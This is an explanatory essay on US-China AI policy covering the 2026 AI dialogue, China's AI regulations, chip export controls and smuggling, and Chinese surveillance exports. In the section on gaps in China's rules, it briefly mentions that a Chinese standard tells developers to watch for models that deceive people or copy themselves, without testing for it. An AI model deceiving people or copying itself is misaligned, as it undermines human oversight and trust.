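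The two leaders had agreed in May to start official talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After the September summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of the same outcomes, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and never uses the words "super intelligence". The omission is some evidence that Beijing was not trying to present itself as a contender for superintelligence.

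The channel's purpose is still vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for permanent human control, but doesn't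 mention military decisions. The most concrete promise therefore appears only in the American account. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A government that was secretly racing would have every reason to talk about human control, so its export policy would be better evidence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) noted public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese labs said that no one had pressed them to stop publishing their weights. If Beijing imposes such limits, it will have started to treat its best models as strategic assets, and the case for a state-led race will be stronger.

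### The rules China already had

Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of the second claim in 2018, in a warning to the Senate about facial recognition. In 2024 a campaign against California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta, Zuckerberg's company, used the same argument against state AI laws in general.

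When Zuckerberg spoke, China had a cybersecurity law but no binding rules written for AI. Since then, its regulators have written more of these rules than regulators almost anywhere else.

| In force from | What it covers | What companies must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms with the regulator, let users switch off personal recommendations, and stop charging regular customers unfair prices |
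| 10 January 2023 | Synthetic images, voices and video | Label them, check users' identities, and have users get a person's consent before altering their face or voice |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services such as chatbots | Use lawful training data, uphold "core socialist values", and pass a security assessment before opening an influential service to the public |
| 1 June 2025 | Face recognition | Offer people another way to identify themselves, and register any store of more than 100,000 faces |
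| 1 September 2025 | Labelling | Put a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Face higher fines for security failures; AI enters the law for the first time, with a commitment to monitor its risks |

The regulator also proposed rules for companion chatbots in the last days of 2025. Under the draft, a company would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

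Scholars often call this approach "vertical" because regulators take one use of AI at a time, and contrast it with the European Union's "horizontal" law for the whole field (Yu, 2026, *China's Approach to AI*). The State Council did include a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but then dropped it.

### What the rules leave open

Most of these rules control what people see and read. For example, the standard that developers use to prepare for a security assessment lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system and then covering discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need a separate set of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The standard tells developers to watch for models that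 deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but it sets no test or pass mark for these risks.

A second gap is that the 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own laboratory does not need an assessment. People who expect AI to build its own successors worry about this kind of internal use.

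By 2026, American law on catastrophic risk from frontier models was stricter than Chinese law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The claim that China has no AI rules is badly wrong, though China has almost none on this kind of risk.

### Does regulation lose the race?

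China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Between May 2024 and January 2025, with those rules in force, the gap between the best Chinese and American models fell from 14 months to about four. American companies had no comparable federal rules in that period. Regulation might have slowed Chinese companies, but it clearly didn't stop them from closing most of the gap.

China's rules on generative AI did hold back its developers somewhat. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Beijing also seems to have worried about the burden on developers. Its first draft, in April 2023, required everything a chatbot generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy.

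The American debate after DeepSeek released R1 shows how little people checked what rules China had. R1 came out on the day Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The order mainly required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. For almost a year and a half, China had already required its companies to pass an assessment before launch.

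The better argument for Zuckerberg's side is that regulation could cause enough delay to use up a lead of a few months, as the waiting period Amodei wants could. But SB 1047 would have required no licence and no fixed wait, and the largest companies were already running their own safety tests. Its opponents never estimated how long a delay it would cause, so their prediction is too vague to test. Zuckerberg was partly right about facial recognition, where Chinese companies led, but police video helped them at least as much as loose rules did. Chinese regulators have since restricted companies' use of the technology, though the police have much more freedom.

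### How a false race becomes a real one

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between racing for AGI and holding back to make it safe. These numbers show how much A values each outcome:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

For A, the best outcome is that both hold back, worth 4, and the worst is to hold back alone, worth 0. Racing is worth 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races. If A believes that B is racing with probability p, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3 − p, so A should hold back as long as p is below one third. If an adviser wrongly convinces A that p is one half, A races. B can see this and races too, which makes the adviser's estimate appear correct.

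This only works if A would rather hold back when B does. If A thinks that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, racing alone might be worth 6 to A instead of 3. Then racing is worth 6 − 4p and holding back 4 − 4p, so A races whatever it believes about B. The false claim about China's intentions therefore matters a great deal if A prefers mutual restraint, but not if A expects the winner to dominate. People who want to prevent a race have to correct both the belief about China and the belief in a decisive advantage, because correcting only the one about China may achieve nothing.

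Some of this has happened. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden White House came to see AI policy mainly as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". When the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it had made life much harder for people in China arguing for safety rules. A year later, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators were saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a loop in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. They found that American officials took DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as a sign that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese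 state media took them as a sign that the blockade had failed.

But there are other explanations for much of the rivalry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be spending heavily to beat each other even if China had no AI industry. Beijing wanted its own advanced chips long before anyone in Washington talked about AGI, and the Politburo's statement of April 2023 was probably a response more to ChatGPT than to American strategy. No public Chinese document presents a policy on AGI as a response to an American one. The clearest sign of a self-fulfilling race would be a Chinese crash programme launched in response to American fears of one, but none has appeared. The nearest thing so far is the American Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI by pooling the computers and data of the federal laboratories. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan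 Project.

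## Did US chip controls hold China back or speed its independence?

The export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 have done some of both. They have left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have had, and they have pushed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and China is still far from matching Nvidia in the quality or number of its AI chips.

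### Two predictions

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote that the government was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Allen was describing the aim, not promising that it would work, but after ChatGPT appeared in November, many people came to believe that Chinese AI would stall for lack of chips.

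The prediction that the controls would speed China's independence came mostly from companies that sold to China and so had a commercial reason to make it. Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch company ASML, said in January 2023 that China would develop its own chipmaking machines if it couldn't buy them, though it would take time. That May, Jensen Huang said much the same about Nvidia's chips.

Both predictions can come true, since a country that can't buy chips can fall behind this year but depend less on foreign suppliers in ten years because it learned to make its own. Neither side gave a date, so it makes sense to judge the period up to December 2026 separately from the years around 2030.

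The answer also depends on what is measured. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI, not semiconductors. If so, whether they held China back should be judged by how much compute its developers could use and how good their models were.

### Design, lithography and memory

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and writes CUDA, the software developers use to program them. The 2022 rule banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The rule was meant to stop China from assembling enough chips to build or run AI models on a large scale, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. American rules also apply to factories abroad that use American equipment, so Taiwan's TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Huawei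 therefore needs a factory in China to make its Ascend series, China's leading AI chips.

SMIC runs China's best chip factories, and their main limit is lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a pattern onto a disc of silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019, so SMIC has to use older machines with 193-nanometre light. It can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but every extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best mass-production process, at 7 nanometres, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin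 chips.

The third bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. An AI chip constantly has to fetch a model's weights, and with ordinary memory it would spend much of its time waiting. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and America's Micron make nearly all HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity.

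These limits have shaped Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950. Its predecessor, the 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects land at random, so the share of pieces without any is roughly

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre (a figure chosen only for illustration), 14 per cent of the large pieces would work and 30 per cent of the small ones. Huawei is also making half of this year's chips with memory similar to the kind in phones. They are adequate for reading a user's question but slow at writing the answer.

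### Four years of changing rules

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says US chip controls have tightened "in fits and starts" since 2022.

| Date | What Washington changed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Banned sales of chips at or above the A100's level, and of tools for advanced factories | Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips |
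| October 2023 | Changed the limits to cover the H800 | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM |
| April to July 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then promised to grant licences | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case | Nvidia sold some, then stopped in November |
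| November 2026 | Required licences for foreign data centres that provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get one |

Allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China was the biggest US retreat from the controls. The chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, and Huawei did not plan to match it before the end of 2027. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips went through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors, without explaining why, that the company was no longer shipping them, according to a Reuters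 report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### How much compute Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To compare chips of different strength, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
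| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is about seven times as powerful. Huawei's total computing power is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's margin of error.

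This compares two companies rather than two countries. Alibaba, Cambricon and others also make AI chips in China, as Google and Amazon do in the United States. Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than on paper, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting far more of them into one system.

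McGuire had reached a similar percentage in December 2025 with very different chip counts. The Commerce Department had said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire tested a scenario of 800,000, which he considered very aggressive, and found that Huawei's output would still be only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is now 800,000. The Commerce Department therefore badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could deliver, though many of them contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

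If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects these figures to be 11 and 9 by 2028, so Nvidia would still lead by about 100 times. These estimates probably understate what Huawei will ship, because they leave out chips that use other memory. The 750,000 such chips in this year's output are equivalent to about 375,000 H100s, which alone is 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's total. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but it could change those plans if HBM stays scarce.

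The controls probably explain much of China's chip shortage. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before 2022. If Chinese companies were still buying a fifth of its output, they would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year, more than five times what Huawei makes. The estimate is crude because Beijing might have favoured Huawei anyway, and Chinese companies obtained some of those chips despite the ban.

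### Why Chinese models stayed close

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. If compute matters so much, China's parity in models needs explaining.

The controls had gaps from the start. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for a year, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. TSMC also made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules, according to McGuire. Each Ascend 910C needs two, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Epoch expects the stockpiled memory to run out this year.

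*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have been smuggled into China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Most of the evidence it presents comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. That gap proves little alone, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that can be legally sold to China. The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of a server full of advanced AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the smuggling trade is worth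 at least about $11 billion in 2026.

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent time on one in Malaysia or the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's AI compute. The figure shows only what is plausible, since no government published the actual amount.

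The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, brought both practices into the news. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that on 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade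 Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

The new rule on renting came a few days before the blacklisting. Unusually for an export rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it for BIS, according to BIS (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s, roughly a third as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from home.

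DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At six calculations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on about the same amount of text, so it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. V3 still did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. American companies can use the same methods, so efficiency doesn't close the compute gap, but it lets a follower reach last year's level with much less compute. Training on American models' answers helped in the same way.

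Even without any of this, a large gap in compute means a fairly short delay. McGuire writes that the compute for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Suppose a country's largest training run is proportional to its total compute. If it has G times less than the leader, it will need

t = ln G / ln 4.2

years to do what the leader does today. With a sevenfold gap, which is about what separates the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI compute, that is 16 months. The measured gap between models is three to eight months, so the other factors seem to have saved Chinese developers the better part of a year.

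The prediction that controls would choke Chinese AI therefore failed up to December 2026, but the weaker prediction that they would slow it partly held up. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the V3.2 technical paper, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem its competitors shared.

### The case that the controls backfired

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the best case that the controls sped up China's independence. It argues that they overcame Chinese companies' reluctance to buy Chinese chips, which Beijing had failed to do for decades. The state had put an estimated $150 billion into the industry since 2014, but customers preferred better foreign products. Once Washington could cut off foreign supplies at any time, buying Chinese chips became a sensible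 precaution.

China has made impressive progress in some areas. Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 per cent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to have half of China's AI chip market this year. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips. A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers has reportedly built an EUV machine from parts of older ones.

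Market share is a poor measure of progress here, though. If Chinese designers sell 10 chips in a market of 100 and a ban then cuts foreign sales from 90 to 10, their share rises from 10 to 50 per cent even though they sell no more chips. Most of the equipment gains also seem to be in older kinds of chip. Beijing had started its drive for self-reliance eight years before the controls. In 2025 Chinese chips met about 30 per cent of the country's demand, far short of Beijing's 70 per cent target.

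SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are weaker evidence than they seem that US chip controls backfired. The analysis firm TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the controls began, so the controls can't have caused that breakthrough. When Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a phone in August 2023, many Americans took it as proof that the controls had failed. SMIC still hasn't got much beyond 7 nanometres. On this point CSIS agrees with McGuire that the equipment controls have held.

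Beijing's own behaviour fits the backfire argument better. After Trump reopened H200 sales, the government told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and it was reportedly planning a cap on imports. McGuire had regarded Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic. He had also considered a scenario in which China imported three million H200s in 2026, or 750,000 a quarter. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from these sales last quarter, which at about $30,000 a chip is only 80,000 chips. Slow American licensing may explain part of the shortfall, but a government that only wanted the chips would hardly have discouraged its companies from buying them.

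Through the end of 2026, the prediction that US chip controls would backfire partly held up. Chinese companies buy more Chinese chips, and the Chinese government now accepts real drawbacks to keep it that way. But China hasn't replaced Nvidia, and many of Huawei's chips still depend on foreign parts that are running out.

### The gap in 2030

Rhodium Group's December report estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use, including what they rent, under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces the rule on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume Washington closes the unregulated routes. The 2030 results depend on how fast China expands its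 own chip production.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

On Rhodium's figures, backfire can cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but can't make them worse than looser ones. Even if strict controls guaranteed fast Chinese growth and looser ones guaranteed slow growth, which is the strongest form of the backfire argument, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. In every other case, strict controls leave the United States further ahead.

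The comparison leaves out the revenue Nvidia would lose, the possibility that Beijing would retaliate, and whatever influence Washington would give up that it now gets from China's dependence on American chips. The figures also stop in 2030, just when a Chinese EUV machine might start to matter. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. By the formula above, moving from a sevenfold gap to a twelvefold one would add only about four and a half months to China's delay.

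It is too early to judge either prediction over the long term. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about an eighth to a sixth of its forecast for Nvidia in 2028. Huawei plans to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of circuits vertically, but its first Ascend chip made that way is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

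China will probably become independent in running models well before it does in training them. Answering users depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, and Epoch's price estimates put Huawei's best chip level with Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who make the same distinction. One said Chinese chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Another expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for "quite some time" and named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck.

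## Did the Digital Silk Road spread China's surveillance state?

From about 2018, while Washington was restricting what China could buy, American think tanks, newspapers and members of Congress warned that Chinese companies were exporting the tools of a police state along with phone networks. In 2020 the editors of the *Washington Post* wrote that Beijing was using these tools to "build a world in its image". *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), the most thorough study of the question, quotes that line at the start.

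The warning is that China sells surveillance tools widely, that the tools make governments more repressive, and that buyers become dependent on Beijing. China does sell these tools almost everywhere. Huawei's projects seem to have made autocracies moderately more repressive online, while democracies showed no consistent change. Dependence is the weakest of the three claims, because buyers have mixed suppliers, bargained, and cancelled deals, though a poor country would struggle to pay to replace a Huawei phone network.

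### A label that companies could put on or take off

The Digital Silk Road is the technology side of the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has financed and built roads, ports and power stations abroad since 2013. Beijing named it in a 2015 policy paper. The programme covers phone networks, undersea cables, data centres and "smart cities", in which cameras and sensors feed a control room used to help manage traffic or policing.

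Nobody publishes a list of Digital Silk Road projects. Bartholomew (2019), speaking for the commission that advises Congress on China, told senators that even the Belt and Road had no official definition of what counts as a project. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, describes the Digital Silk Road as a flexible framework and says companies and local governments sometimes apply the label to their existing commercial projects.

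The Chinese government and Chinese companies now use the label "Digital Silk Road" much less. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) reviewed the initiative's first ten years for CNAS. At least 146 countries have signed agreements to join the Belt and Road, but only 16 have signed one for the Digital Silk Road, and none has done so since 2020. Chinese policy documents also mention it less often than they did between 2015 and 2018. According to the review, Washington's campaign against Huawei made a visible link to the Chinese state bad for business, so companies dropped the name and kept selling.

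That is plausible, but the review also concludes that the initiative "has largely disappeared because it has succeeded". If more mentions would have meant growth and fewer mean success, counting mentions can't show whether the initiative succeeded. The review defines the initiative as any spread of Chinese digital technology that the state has "enabled", including through domestic subsidies. That covers nearly everything Huawei sells abroad, so a claim about the Digital Silk Road becomes a claim about Chinese technology exports in general.

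Chilukuri and Scanlon report that investment grew by 794 per cent in 2022 and by another 905 per cent in 2023, a ninetyfold rise over the two years. Their chart never goes above $18 billion a year, so investment in 2021 must have been about $200 million or less, and the huge percentages mostly reflect that small starting point.

### Where the famous numbers came from

The most quoted figure for the Digital Silk Road is $79 billion. Prasso (2019), in *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain*, a Bloomberg article, took it from RWR Advisory Group, a Washington consulting firm, and didn't say what it covered. According to JIIA, a Japanese foreign affairs institute, RWR was adding up Chinese technology projects worldwide, notably in India and Mexico. Neither country has joined the Belt and Road. Science Focus' *The Digital Silk Road* put $200 billion in its headline. AidData,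 an American research group that tracks Chinese development finance, recorded $1.6 billion of Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017, but that figure covers a single company and only the deals that researchers could find.

The other two numbers are about "Safe Cities", Huawei's name for the policing version of a smart city. A typical package includes cameras, face and number-plate recognition, and a command centre. In 2019 CSIS's *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”* counted 73 agreements in 52 countries. An agreement could be a signed contract or a memorandum of understanding, which commits the parties to little, and it could cover a whole country or a single commercial development. CCAS's *China-Technology Exports*, an Indian summary, reported the 73 agreements as "more than 73 cities".

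The figure of 700 cities in over 100 countries comes from Huawei's *2018 Annual Report*, which said the company's safe city products "serve" that many without explaining what counts as serving a city. The same report also said 700 cities had chosen Huawei as a partner for "digital transformation", a term that could cover a tax website. It claimed smart city projects in 160 cities in over 40 countries. Huawei's *2019 Annual Report* again described the 700 cities as digital transformation partners.

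Even careful researchers have repeated these numbers. Chilukuri and Scanlon credit Huawei with 160 smart cities in over 100 countries on one page and with more than 700 cities on another. Carter and Carter report Huawei's surveillance systems in 230 cities by 2018 and 700 by 2019. The lower number came from an Australian think tank's list and the higher one matches Huawei's own claim, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the company's business tripled in a year.

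Later evidence supports the claim that China sells surveillance tools widely, since even the strictest count includes dozens of countries. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, make about 60 per cent of the surveillance cameras sold worldwide. The size of the trade in police systems, as opposed to cameras in shops and car parks, remains unknown.

### Who buys

CSIS found that 71 per cent of Huawei's agreements were in countries that Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, considers "partly free" or "not free". About 56 per cent of all countries fell into those two groups at the time, so they were modestly overrepresented. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite the 71 per cent figure as proof that illiberal regimes are the most likely buyers, but a country's income predicted an agreement about as well as its freedom rating did.

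Carter and Carter examined this more formally, using AidData's 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries. Governments were more likely to get a project if their country had more people, lower incomes, or existing Chinese aid. Excluding Indonesia, by far the biggest recipient, autocracies received nearly 70 per cent of the money, and Costa Rica was the only one of the top 20 recipients that Freedom House rated "free", according to CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a Stanford summary of the study. But once Carter and Carter controlled for population, income and aid, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get a project. Coup attempts and natural resources made no difference either.

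Exports of face recognition software follow a different pattern. According to Carter and Carter, Martin Beraja and his co-authors found that these exports go disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of political unrest. That makes sense, since every government wants a phone network, but a government that fears protests has a special reason to want software that can pick out faces in a crowd. The finding that regime type doesn't matter therefore applies to Huawei's general business, about 90 per cent of which, by value, was communications equipment.

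### What happened after Huawei arrived

It's hard to tell whether these projects cause repression, because nobody can observe what Uganda would have been like without Huawei. Comparing buyers with non-buyers isn't enough, since buyers were already poorer and closer to China.

Carter and Carter used a generalised version of the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison country out of real ones. Suppose country A signs a Huawei contract in 2010, and in the years before, its censorship score was always close to the average of countries B and C, which never bought from Huawei. By 2015, B's score is 1.2 and C's is 0.8, so their average is 1.0. If A's score is 1.4, the estimated effect of the contract is 0.4. The version Carter and Carter used works out patterns shared by many non-buyers and how closely each buyer followed them before its purchase, but the logic is the same.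 It can also handle contracts that start in different years and effects that take a few years to appear.

They did this separately for autocracies and democracies, requiring at least five years of data before each purchase. The outcomes are ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. The table shows the results for countries that received at least one project worth $1 million or more, with the 95 per cent margin of error. Positive numbers mean more repression.

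| Kind of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking political websites | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.08 ± 0.10 |
| Shutting down the internet | 0.43 ± 0.20 | −0.13 ± 0.26 |
| Monitoring social media | 0.40 ± 0.32 | 0.20 ± 0.26 |
| Arrests for online posts | 0.21 ± 0.15 | −0.18 ± 0.34 |

On website blocking, the average autocracy scored 0.94, about the same as Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scored −1.28, about the same as France. An effect of 0.40 is 18 per cent of that 2.22-point gap. Carter and Carter put the effect on blocking, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. Their own numbers for blocking give 13 to 22 per cent, depending on the size of the project, so their summary slightly overstates the effect on blocking. The effects grew with time, and ten years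 after a purchase, shutdowns had risen by about 35 per cent of the gap.

These are moderate effects. Most of the difference between an autocracy's internet and a democracy's was there before Huawei arrived.

### How far to trust the result

Several checks make the result more convincing. Bigger projects had bigger effects, with the effect on blocking rising from 0.28 for projects of at least $250,000 to 0.48 for those of at least $10 million. Broadband and phone lines in general had no effect on repression, which suggests the result isn't just due to countries getting online. Chinese aid and weapons sales had no similar effect on the experts' scores, so the experts probably weren't marking countries down simply because China was visibly active there. Freedom House's separate ratings of internet freedom gave similar results.

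The most serious remaining problem is timing. A president who decides in 2012 to crush the opposition may buy Huawei equipment that year and also start blocking websites. The synthetic control allows for trends visible before the purchase, but not for a change of mind that happened at the same time. The small size of the projects adds to this concern. The median project cost $1.2 million, and one promised to Kampala, Uganda's capital, in 2014 consisted of 20 cameras at 10 places, which can't block websites. If projects of that size go along with a national rise in censorship, they may partly reflect a government that was already tightening control, or a larger relationship with Huawei that AidData didn't record.

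Carter and Carter argue that missing contracts make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group had secretly bought from Huawei too. That is right if the missing contracts are the only source of error. But the underestimate wouldn't cancel out a bias from governments that bought equipment because they were planning a crackdown.

The finding of "no effect" in democracies is also less reassuring than it sounds. For social media monitoring, the estimated effect in democracies is half that in autocracies, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The two groups do clearly differ on blocking and shutdowns. Carter and Carter also found that democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to monitor social media and shut down the internet after a Huawei project. The data end in 2017, before most of today's AI surveillance products existed,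 and don't show what each project included.

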